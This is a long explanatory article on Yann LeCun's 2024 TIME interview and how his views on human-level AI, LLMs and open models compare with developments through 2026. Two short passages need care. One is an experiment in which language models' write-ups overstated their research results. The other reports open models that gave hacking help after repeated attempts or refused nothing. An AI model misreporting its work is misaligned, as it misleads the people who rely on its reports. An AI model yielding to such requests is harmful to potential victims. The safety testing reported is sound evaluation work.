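# Yann LeCun's February 2024 TIME interview on human-level AI, open models and AI risk

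## What LeCun told TIME, and how far away he put human-level AI

Yann LeCun is a French-born computer scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, the branch of AI in which programs called neural networks learn from examples by adjusting many internal numbers. In the late 1980s he and his colleagues at Bell Labs designed what TIME described as the first neural network to recognise handwritten numbers with high accuracy. It was an early convolutional network, a design that later made image recognition far more reliable. LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. At the start of 2024 he was a professor at New York University and the chief AI scientist of Meta, the company that owns Facebook.

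TIME journalist Billy Perrigo interviewed LeCun on 26 January 2024. The magazine gave LeCun a TIME100 Impact Award at a ceremony in Dubai on 11 February and published a condensed and edited text of the interview on 13 February. In it, LeCun argued that the leading kind of AI would not reach human-level intelligence, that the future of AI had to be open source, and that the idea of AI taking over the world overnight was preposterous. Perrigo challenged him on several answers. In his newsletter, Perrigo called himself agnostic about whether AI threatens human survival, but he expected models with 10 or 100 times more computing power to do strange things, and he wanted to scrutinize LeCun's confidence.

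### The systems and the vocabulary of early 2024

The most capable AI systems at the time were large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest well-known model, and Meta's latest was Llama 2.

People could use GPT-4 through online services such as ChatGPT, but they could not download it. Meta let anyone download the weights of Llama 2, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, so Llama 2 is called an open-weight model. LeCun called it open source, as many people do, but purists object because a developer can release the weights while keeping the training data and code private.

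Reasoning models did not reach the public until September 2024, when OpenAI released o1. These are language models trained further, largely by trial and reward, to work through a problem at length before answering. Agents, AI systems that use tools such as a browser to carry out tasks over many steps, were still rudimentary at the time of the interview. So when LeCun talked about what LLMs could not do, he had in mind systems that began answering at once and produced one token after another.

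In January 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would try to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term has no agreed definition, but most people use it for AI that broadly matches human abilities. Meta also moved LeCun's research group, FAIR, into the part of the company that makes products. When Perrigo asked whether more computing power and data would turn LLMs into AGI, LeCun said "I hate the term" and explained that "human intelligence is not general at all". People are good at the things people need to do. He preferred to speak of human-level AI, but admitted that he had lost the battle over the name.

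On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun described intelligence as a collection of skills and the ability to learn new ones efficiently, and said that nobody can rank two different minds on a single scale. Two years later, at an AI summit in India (*Fireside Conversation*, Digital Watch, 2026), he added that no test could establish that machines had overtaken people, since they already beat people on a growing number of narrow tasks. If his objection is right, no forecast can name the point at which machines reach human level, and a critic who wants to show that human-level AI has arrived early will have trouble getting him to agree.

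### The claims

LeCun made several kinds of claim in the interview, and events are much more relevant to some than to others. The quotations below are from the text TIME printed.

| Subject | LeCun's words | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | "not a path towards human-level intelligence" | Forecast. An LLM that reached human level would refute it; nothing can confirm it quickly. |
| Language models | "they can't really reason" | Statement of fact about the models of the day. Tests can check it, for those models and for later ones. |
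| Timing | "not just around the corner" | Forecast, with no date attached. |
| Open models | "the future has to be open source" | Mostly a value judgement, which he rested on democracy and cultural diversity. |
| Misuse | "current systems are really not that smart" | Statement of fact, about whether LLMs help people make bioweapons. Experiments can check it. |
| Takeover | "The desire to dominate is not correlated with intelligence at all" | Argument, by analogy with people and orangutans. |
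| Takeover | AI systems "will be subservient to us" | Forecast. The behaviour of later systems is evidence. |
| Takeover | "my good AI against your bad AI" | Argument about whether defenders would win. |
| Takeover | "It's not going to happen in one day" | Forecast about pace. |

Perrigo's question used "preposterous" to describe the whole idea that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control. LeCun himself used the word at the end of the interview to describe a narrower scenario, in which somebody switches on a gigantic computer and it takes over the world a minute later. Many people who worry about AI do not expect that either. But LeCun also rejects the broader worry, and he still did in October 2026. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported that month that he was not worried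 "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

### The dates LeCun has given

In the printed interview, LeCun did not say how many years away human-level AI was. He said that machines would first have to pass through simpler forms of intelligence, such as a cat's, and that "we're still very far from that". Perrigo wrote in his newsletter that LeCun believes human-level AI is "years away", but this is a summary, not a quotation.

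He was firmer elsewhere that winter. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun says he expects AGI "clearly not in the next 5 years"* takes its headline from a statement that DailyAI's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun argues that AGI is far from imminent* (2023) traced to a LinkedIn post of December 2023. He was answering industry figures such as Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, who had just predicted that AI would match human intelligence within five years. On 24 January, two days before he met Perrigo, he gave a lecture at the University of Washington. His slides, LeCun (2024), include the line "we are nowhere near human-level AI today". The examples below it are ones he has used ever since: a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours, and a ten-year-old can clear the dinner table at the first attempt.

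LeCun gave a longer estimate on the Fridman podcast in March 2024 and explained why. AI systems would need to learn from video how the world works, have a large memory, and be able to reason and plan, including planning at several levels of detail at once. He said each of these would take a while, and getting them all to work together would take "at least a decade and probably much more" (2034 at the earliest), because researchers would run into problems that nobody had yet seen.

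Later in 2024, LeCun's estimates sounded nearer. In May he spoke to the Financial Times for *Meta AI chief says large language models will not reach human intelligence*. A blog post about that interview, *AI needs something completely different* (2024), says he predicted that his own approach could take up to ten years, though this is second-hand and "up to" may be the blogger's phrase. The approach relies on a world model, an AI system's internal model of how its surroundings change, which lets it predict the results of actions. LeCun's design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts abstract summaries of what comes next instead of every pixel or word. In October, according to TechCrunch's *Meta's AI chief says world models are key to 'human-level AI'* (2024), he told an audience that getting all the parts to work would take "years", "if not a decade", and afterwards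 put human-level AI "years to decades" away. He said Zuckerberg kept asking him how long it would take. In December, around the time OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, he told a panel at Johns Hopkins University that AGI was several years off but not decades, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief LeCun says next-gen AI needs emotions to set goals*.

The claim that LeCun now expects human-level AI in five to ten years comes from the summary of a July 2025 talk in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), but the transcript on the same page does not support it. LeCun did say that machines might match or surpass people in nearly all domains "possibly within the next decade". But five years was the shortest time he could imagine for "being on a good path" to human-level intelligence, not for reaching it. He added that it could take ten years or more, and that longer was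 more likely because the work is "almost always harder than we think".

LeCun appears to have put no number of years on human-level AI in 2026. At the Indian summit in February, the moderator asked him whether humanity would create the smartest mind it had ever known, and whether it would do so in our lifetime. LeCun, who was 65, answered, "Maybe in the lifetime of some people here, possibly not in mine". Later he said that the field was still very far from human-level AI, immediately corrected himself to say that it was getting close, and ruled out superintelligent systems within two years. In Seoul on 12 October he said only that AI advances gradually and in many areas, so no all-powerful system could suddenly appear; *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) quoted no date. He also gave no date in an interview clip that circulated at the end of November, in which he repeated that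 training on text alone will never be enough for human-level AI (IT之家, *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*, 2026).

By then he had left Meta (in November 2025) and founded AMI Labs, which builds world models and raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to the forecasting firm FutureSearch. FutureSearch also reports that he hinted AMI might not have a product for about five years, but that timeline is for the company, not for human-level AI. He now has a financial interest in the view that LLMs fall short. In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, an interview by one of AMI's investors, he answers "Absolutely no" when asked whether today's models will reach human level. He held that view well before he founded AMI, though, so his financial interest does not explain it.

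LeCun's statements in late 2024 suggest that his estimate had shortened, but they are the least precise of the set, and his later statements suggest otherwise. He first gave a minimum of five years, then a minimum of ten. For some months he seemed to treat ten years as closer to an upper limit, before returning to the view that it would more likely take longer. The milestone he was estimating also changed. In December 2023 it was AGI as the industry uses the term. With Fridman, and again in October 2024, it was the completion of his own research programme. In India he was asked about a mind smarter than any human's, which is a higher bar than human-level AI. His statements best fit the reading that he has thought all along that human-level AI is roughly ten years away, and probably more, with his wording depending on who asked and how. The date implied by such an estimate moves later as time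 passes, so ten years meant 2034 when he spoke to Fridman and 2035 when he gave the July 2025 talk.

### Other people's dates

In the spring of 2024, LeCun looked like a sceptic next to people who expected human-level AI within a few years. The Next Web's *Meta's AI chief* (2024) compared his view with three forecasts from the preceding month: five years from Huang, three years from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, and the end of 2025 from Elon Musk. When Musk's date passed, no AI system could do everything people do.

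LeCun was not a sceptic by the standards of his profession. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published by Katja Grace and colleagues in January 2024, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had papers at leading AI venues. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. LeCun's "at least a decade" allowed for human-level AI much sooner. The survey's dates also depended heavily on how the milestone was defined. For all human occupations becoming fully automatable, which sounds like nearly the same milestone, the 50% date was 2116.

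The forecasts from 2026 are just as hard to compare. In January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said human-level AGI was "five to 10 years" away. Fortune (2026) reported that LeCun insisted at the same event that LLMs would never reach it. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, said 2047. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil put his median for full automation at 2040. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI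 rapidly improves AI, produces systems better than any human expert before 2029.

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it had advanced so fast in mathematics.

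LeCun judges human-level AI by everyday physical tasks, such as a teenager driving or a child clearing the dinner table. The Forecasting Research Institute's question leaves out physical work, and success in mathematics is weak evidence of physical ability, so AI could pass the institute's milestone and LeCun could still consistently say it was nowhere near human level. His estimate is compatible with a median of 2040 or 2050 but conflicts with Patel's. If AI matched the best experts in every field by 2030, including surgeons and on-site engineers, it would do so four years before the earliest date LeCun allowed in March 2024.

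## Whether language models lead to human-level AI

LeCun predicted late dates for human-level AI because he thought most of the industry was building the wrong kind of system. He told TIME that LLMs were useful and that it was astonishing how they worked at scale. But he said that people and animals understand the physical world, have a working memory, can reason about something for a long time and can plan a series of actions to reach a goal. No AI system at the time, he said, had these abilities. He said LLMs could plan only the kinds of things that were in their training data, and while discussing bioweapons he added that "they can't invent new things".

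He attributed most of this to LLMs lacking knowledge of how objects behave, which babies learn by watching the world for months before they can speak. In his view, hardly anyone writes that knowledge down, and without it LLMs make stupid mistakes and hallucinate (make false statements confidently). LeCun thought a system that could learn as a baby does, and could also plan and had short-term memory, might reach the level of a cat. On the Fridman podcast, he gave a separate reason for doubting that LLMs reason: they do a fixed amount of computation for each token, however hard the question is.

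Perrigo put a simple version of the opposing view to LeCun, that more computing power and data would be enough to reach human-level AI. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had found that prediction error falls smoothly as models, data and computing power grow. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in 2023 that models gain understanding as this error falls. He gave the example of a detective novel, where a model has to follow the plot to predict the culprit's name on the last page. On this view, text is a record of the world, and predicting it well enough requires a model of the world. Developers could then supply whatever was still missing by training the model further on problems with known answers and by giving it pictures, video and tools.

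### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun backed his case with a calculation. An LLM trains on about 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, which makes 2 × 10¹³ bytes. He said a person would need 170,000 years to read it all, which is right for someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun put the flow along the optic nerve at 20 megabytes per second:

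16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 megabytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

That is 58 times the amount of text, which LeCun rounded to 50. The printed interview gives 16,000 hours in one sentence but 60,000 in the multiplication. The second number must be an error, because it would make the ratio 216.

The weakest input in LeCun's comparison is his figure of 20 megabytes per second for vision. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch and colleagues (2006) recorded signals from guinea pig retinas and scaled the result up to the million or so output cells of a human retina. They estimated roughly 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, per second. In talks in 2025, LeCun lowered his figure to 2 megabytes per second and used a larger body of text, and the totals for vision and text came out about equal.

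| Version | Sight over four years (bytes) | Text (bytes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun in January 2024, with 16,000 hours | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹³ | 58 |
| The same with the misprinted 60,000 hours | 4.3 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹³ | 216 |
| Koch and colleagues' rate, one eye | 7.2 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹³ | about 4 |
| Koch and colleagues' rate, both eyes | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹³ | about 7 |
| LeCun in 2025 | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ | about 10¹⁴ | about 1 |

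LeCun's conclusion did not change with the ratio. In July 2026 he still argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). That may be true, but counting bytes cannot show it, because the claim depends on what each source contains. Perrigo objected on this point that text holds the history of human knowledge, while a small child's eyes take in basic facts about space and objects. LeCun replied that most human knowledge never gets into text at all.

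Raw bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. One moment of sight is nearly the same as the next, and most of the detail, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, is useless. LeCun has answered that learning by prediction needs some repetition, since nothing can be predicted from pure noise. That is a fair point, but his own JEPA design deliberately discards most visual detail. Children born blind also develop common sense and a good grasp of space without receiving any of the data he counted, so sight cannot be the only route to that knowledge.

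The calculation is also hard to reconcile with another of LeCun's complaints, that LLMs need enormous amounts of data to become only moderately intelligent. If a child takes in 50 times as many bytes as an LLM, the LLM needs less data, not more. He can fairly say that LLMs need far more *text* than a child ever hears.

### Reasoning and invention

LeCun's statement that LLMs "can't really reason" was defensible in January 2024 but went out of date that same year. OpenAI's o1 wrote out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, so it could use more computation on harder problems even though the computation per token was fixed. The written steps also served as a kind of working memory. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a hard American school mathematics exam, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o.

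Testing whether a model can invent anything requires open problems, because exam problems have known solutions. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Tim Gowers, whom Quanta Magazine quotes in *Transformation*, pointed out that the model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but he did not think any human should get credit for the solution. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, and nobody takes that to mean they invent nothing.

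OpenAI released hundreds more results in October, including one on the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain solutions of an equation, the "nontrivial zeros", all lie on a single line. This would imply that the number of primes up to n stays within roughly √n of a simple estimate. OpenAI's proof showed that the zeros lie at most 3/8 away from the line. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, this already gives most of the hypothesis's consequences for number theory. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts have worked through the proof and understood it.

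Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced the full proof on 20 November, working with the company's model Claude. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected one in about 2035, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs. Every step in a Lean proof is explicit, and a small program called a kernel checks each one.

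The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checking, which took a day. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools compared the theorem it proved with the standard Lean statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted beforehand, and found them identical. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false one. On 25 November Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten version of only about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that six kernels accepted that version too.

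Alpöge did a good deal of the work himself. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, he says he chose to combine two ideas from a much simpler "toy" problem and steered Claude to the right setting for them. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". As an example for specialists, he says the argument needed a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude proposed a chain √X steps long for a sum of length X. He expected this detail to astonish fellow mathematicians.

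Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, thinks current AI could not have produced the Riemann proof alone. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he compares it to the chess computer Deep Blue, an amazing feat of brute force that led to little else. He is probably right that the proof needed Alpöge; Quanta Magazine also says it seems to have required his expertise. The Riemann proof is therefore a poor example of what AI can do unaided. The October results are better examples, since most of them came from a single prompt, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Marcus's "brute force" description is harder to defend, because he based it partly on the proof's length of 250,000 pages, a number that Alpöge has since called a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of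 the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages, and the Lean version shrank to less than half a percent of its original size within a week.

De Toffoli and Duede object on philosophical grounds in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people understanding, which 17 million lines of code do not. This matters a great deal to mathematicians, but it does not affect LeCun's claim that these systems could not reason or invent, because a system can do both without being able to explain itself well.

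LeCun has since changed his position. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, five weeks before the Riemann proof, he said that current AI only replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development (박 reported the remark). He made no such exception in 2024.

How much this exception matters depends on what is special about those two fields. According to Dina, LeCun's answer is that LLMs are good at handling sequences of symbols. Marcus stresses that a computer can check the answers, which is rarely possible in business or biology. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, also thinks checking is what matters, but he draws the much more alarming conclusion that the same methods should work for anything that can definitely be tested, including making better AI. Progress should slow sharply outside symbolic work if LeCun is right, but spread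 to every field where results are easy to test if Yudkowsky is.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked language models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had never seen the human method, in which an AI system teaches itself from its previous mistakes. They could run experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time. The best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement, and the models' write-ups made the results sound better than they were.

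Under both LeCun's exception and Yudkowsky's rule, models should have done better, because the field consists of code and has a score to aim for. One likely reason they did poorly is that Lean can reject a bad step in a proof almost at once, whereas finding out that an idea about training is bad takes an expensive experiment. But Epoch AI tested only one human invention, and a good one, so the result is weak evidence of how models would do on more ordinary research. The evaluation group METR titled its November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

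Results on everyday office work support LeCun more. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do. The six included the two models that lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the systems that had just overturned expectations in mathematics.

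### Whether these are still LLMs

LeCun could reply that he never ruled out systems like these. He was answering a question about training LLMs on more computing power and data. Developers also train the AI that proves theorems by trial and reward, and it can run programs and test its work in Lean. Marcus makes a similar argument, pointing out that Lean is a specialised symbolic system and relies on a library of mathematics that people spent years building.

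The argument has some force against anyone who said in 2024 that scale alone would be enough, but it is a weaker defence of LeCun. Reasoning models still produce one token after another, and they begin as networks trained to predict text. LeCun was still calling the leading systems LLMs in Seoul. He also told TIME that LLMs were not a "road" or a "path" to human-level AI, a claim that also applies to systems built on LLMs. Developers built on LLMs and got reasoning that he had thought would need a different design.

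His complaint about memory has held up better. A model can work only with what fits into its context, the text it can process at once. Agents work around this limit by saving notes to files, but the notes don't change the model's weights, so it doesn't learn from a day's work as a new employee would.

### World models and the physical world

LeCun had spent 12 years at Meta, as Dina notes, when he left to build the alternative. AMI Labs now develops the JEPA approach.

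Training starts with video. The system hides part of a clip, and one network (the encoder) turns the visible part into a list of numbers that summarises it. A second network, the predictor, uses that summary to predict the summary of the hidden part. Since the system doesn't have to redraw the missing pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details. Next, the developers train a predictor on recordings of a robot, so that it learns how each movement changes the summary. Given a picture of the goal, the robot plans by trying out many possible movements inside the model and picking the ones whose predicted outcome comes closest to that picture. Then it makes the first movement, looks again and repeats the process.

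Assran and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, built such a system at Meta and described it in *V-JEPA 2*. They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It then controlled robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, an earlier robot model trained to copy demonstrations, succeeded in 15% of attempts with the cup and 10% with the box.

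Succeeding that often with so little robot data is good evidence for the method. But the million hours of video are a problem for the argument from the four-year-old. They are more than 60 times the child's waking life, yet the system trained on them could do only simple tasks such as moving a cup. Watching a lot of video is clearly not enough, whether because a child also touches and moves things or because JEPA still learns much less from each hour.

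V-JEPA 2 also had help with the pick-and-place tasks; people gave it pictures of the intermediate stages as well as the final one. 김 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다* that Quentin Garrido, a researcher at AMI Labs, told a conference in Seoul in October 2026 about a way to do without the intermediate pictures. One world model chooses intermediate goals, such as reaching the object and lifting it, and a second works out the detailed movements for each. In earlier research this raised a robot arm's success rate from 0% to 70%. Although a toddler can do this task, the result is progress on LeCun's programme, because planning at several levels is one of the abilities he had said AI would need.

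The rival approach starts from language models. Developers take a model trained on text and images and train it further to output robot movements, which makes it a vision-language-action model. In 2023, Google DeepMind's RT-2 enabled a robot arm to use knowledge from its web data to follow instructions about things that never appeared in its robot data. In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence showed its model π0.5 controlling a robot that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in, though not reliably. These results count against LeCun's view that text teaches a machine very little about the physical world.

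Neither approach has passed LeCun's tests. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports his remark in October that AI can prove theorems while robots still struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training. Whether AI has matched a cat is harder to judge, because there is no agreed test for cat-level intelligence. Legged robots can jump and climb over obstacles, but they learn those movements by practising them in simulation.

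Machines can already drive. By the spring of 2025, Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was selling more than 250,000 rides a week with nobody at the wheel. LeCun's example, however, was about learning. A 17-year-old needs some 20 hours of practice, while Waymo's software had needed millions of miles on real roads and billions in simulation. LeCun wants to know why machines need so much more practice than a teenager, and that question is still open.

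The two approaches may end up in the same robot. 김 reports that Garrido proposed using a vision-language-action model to suggest movements quickly and a world model to check where each would lead. LeCun would then be right that robots need world models, but the robot would also rely on a descendant of the LLM. Garrido said the obstacles are that prediction errors add up over a long task and planning takes more and more computation. He thought that putting world models to practical use now mattered more than making their predictions slightly better.

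## Whether powerful models should be open to everyone

LeCun had a low opinion of LLMs, but he expected AI assistants to become the main way people get information. His case for open models starts from that expectation. Perrigo asked whether Meta should keep releasing the weights of its best models as they grew more powerful and approached human level. LeCun said the "first-order answer" was yes.

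LeCun argued that people will stop using search engines and ask AI assistants instead, so nearly everything they read will come through AI systems. In his view, a single company on the American west coast cannot build an assistant that suits every language, culture and set of values, so people around the world will have to help train the assistants, or at least fine-tune them (train a finished model further for a particular use). He expected people to do this only for an open platform, not for a company's private product, and concluded that the future of AI has to be open.

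Zuckerberg had a business reason for the same policy. He told investors in February 2024 that open software often becomes an industry standard, which makes it easier for Meta to bring new ideas into its own products. According to TIME's profile of him, LeCun saw openness as a moral necessity.

LeCun compared open models to Wikipedia, which he said a company could not have produced because it works by having a crowd write it. He also said people need a choice of AI assistants for the same reason they need a diverse press.

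The Wikipedia comparison fits open-weight models badly. Anyone can edit a Wikipedia article for all its readers, whereas someone who fine-tunes Llama changes only their own copy. Releasing weights is more like letting people copy and annotate an encyclopedia that one company wrote. The press comparison is better, but it is an argument for competition. Most newspapers are private businesses that guard their copyright, and the press is diverse because it has many independent owners. Several rival closed assistants could provide diversity too. Open weights do make it much cheaper to enter the market, since a small organisation can adapt a model it could never afford to train.

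LeCun's claim that people will contribute only to an open platform looks wrong. Companies with closed models pay people in many countries to write and grade answers, and they also learn from their users' conversations. But those people have no say in what the companies build.

### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

A company that keeps its model's weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, fix weaknesses and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that a developer who releases the weights loses these options permanently. The main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and whoever has the weights can often remove it with further training. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers did not need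 to retrain it, because it complied after repeated attempts. The safety organisation SaferAI tested another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on offensive hacking and on biology with possible military uses, and it refused nothing, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

AISI also lists benefits of open models. Users can run them privately, without sending data to the developer, and nobody can change the model or take it away from them. Some safety research also needs the weights. But a developer cannot withdraw weights once they are released, so it has to judge correctly beforehand both what the model can do and what other people might modify it to do.

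### What Meta released

| Date | Model | Weights released? |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Llama 3 | Yes |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1, with a version of 405 billion parameters | Yes |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Yes, except for the largest version Meta had announced |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | No |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, small enough for a laptop | Yes |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder, Meta's most capable | No |
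| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Yes |

At the end of the interview, LeCun predicted that Llama 3 would bring better performance and "video multimodality", the ability to handle video as well as text. He was right about performance, but the first Llama 3 models handled only text. Meta experimented with adding video but did not release the results. Llama 3.2 added image input in September 2024. Meta's Muse Spark Open accepts video, images and audio, according to gen-ai.news' *Muse Spark Open is Meta's answer to Qwen, GLM, and Kimi* (2026).

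Llama 4 damaged Meta's reputation. The company later admitted that it had used special unreleased versions of the model to raise its benchmark scores (Fortune, 2026). In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote in an open letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. LeCun announced in November that he was leaving Meta. The first product of the company's new AI laboratory, Muse Spark, was a closed model.

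Zuckerberg changed direction again in August 2026. In his essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he argued for distributing superintelligence widely and called balance of power "the foundation of safety". Fortune (2026) reported that he presented American open models as the answer to Chinese ones. Meta then released Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters that can run on two high-end desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The licence is not fully open, because firms that sell access to the model need a separate agreement once they pass a $20 million threshold, as Lambert explains in *Open Language Models* (2026).

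Perrigo asked LeCun whether openness would still be right for more powerful models, and LeCun said yes. Meta has since released the weights of Muse Spark Open but kept its best model, Muse Wonder, to itself. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, speaking for the company, gave security and performance as reasons.

### How close open models are

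In early 2024, open models were well behind closed ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis gave Llama 2 a combined score of 39.9, compared with 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was itself weaker than GPT-4.

The best open models are now months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open model's score on a general index and finds when a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures are minimums, because closed developers may have had equally good models in private for longer. By this measure, the gap has not steadily narrowed since mid-2024,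 when Meta released Llama 3.1 only 71 days behind.

The gap is wider in hacking, where it matters more for safety. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October, measured on the Chinese model GLM-5.3. AISI had found a gap of four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

Chinese companies now lead open development. Every 2026 model on Lambert's timeline of key open-weight releases is Chinese, and Meta's last entry is Llama 3.1. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. In August, eight of the ten models that handled the most text there had open weights, and seven of those were Chinese. But OpenRouter covers only part of the market, and half the developers in Mozilla's survey used both open and closed models. LeCun was talking about consumer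 assistants, and the best-known ones, ChatGPT and Gemini, run on closed models, so his forecast that "the future has to be open source" has so far come half true.

American companies say that part of the Chinese success is copied through distillation, in which a developer puts huge numbers of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against it, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but the American companies' terms of use restrict it. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November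 2026), an unnamed US official said Washington considers it the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If the official is right, open models are close to the frontier partly because their developers can learn from closed models, and taking the lead would be much harder. Distillation also means that keeping a model's weights secret only partly protects its abilities, since others can copy some of them by training on its answers.

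### Diversity, and Project Tapestry

Open models have brought some of the diversity LeCun wanted. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model and released the weights, data and code. The Swiss case is unusual, as Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the official definition of open source AI requires.

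LeCun now accepts that downloading an open model is not the same as helping to make it. "Most of the world downloads the result," he says in AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*. "Almost no one shapes the process." This significantly corrects the argument he gave TIME, in which people everywhere would help to train an open model. He still holds the first part of that argument, and warned at a United Nations event in 2026 that a handful of assistants from American and Chinese companies would narrow the world's opinion, culture and language, according to G20 Interfaith Forum's *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1*.

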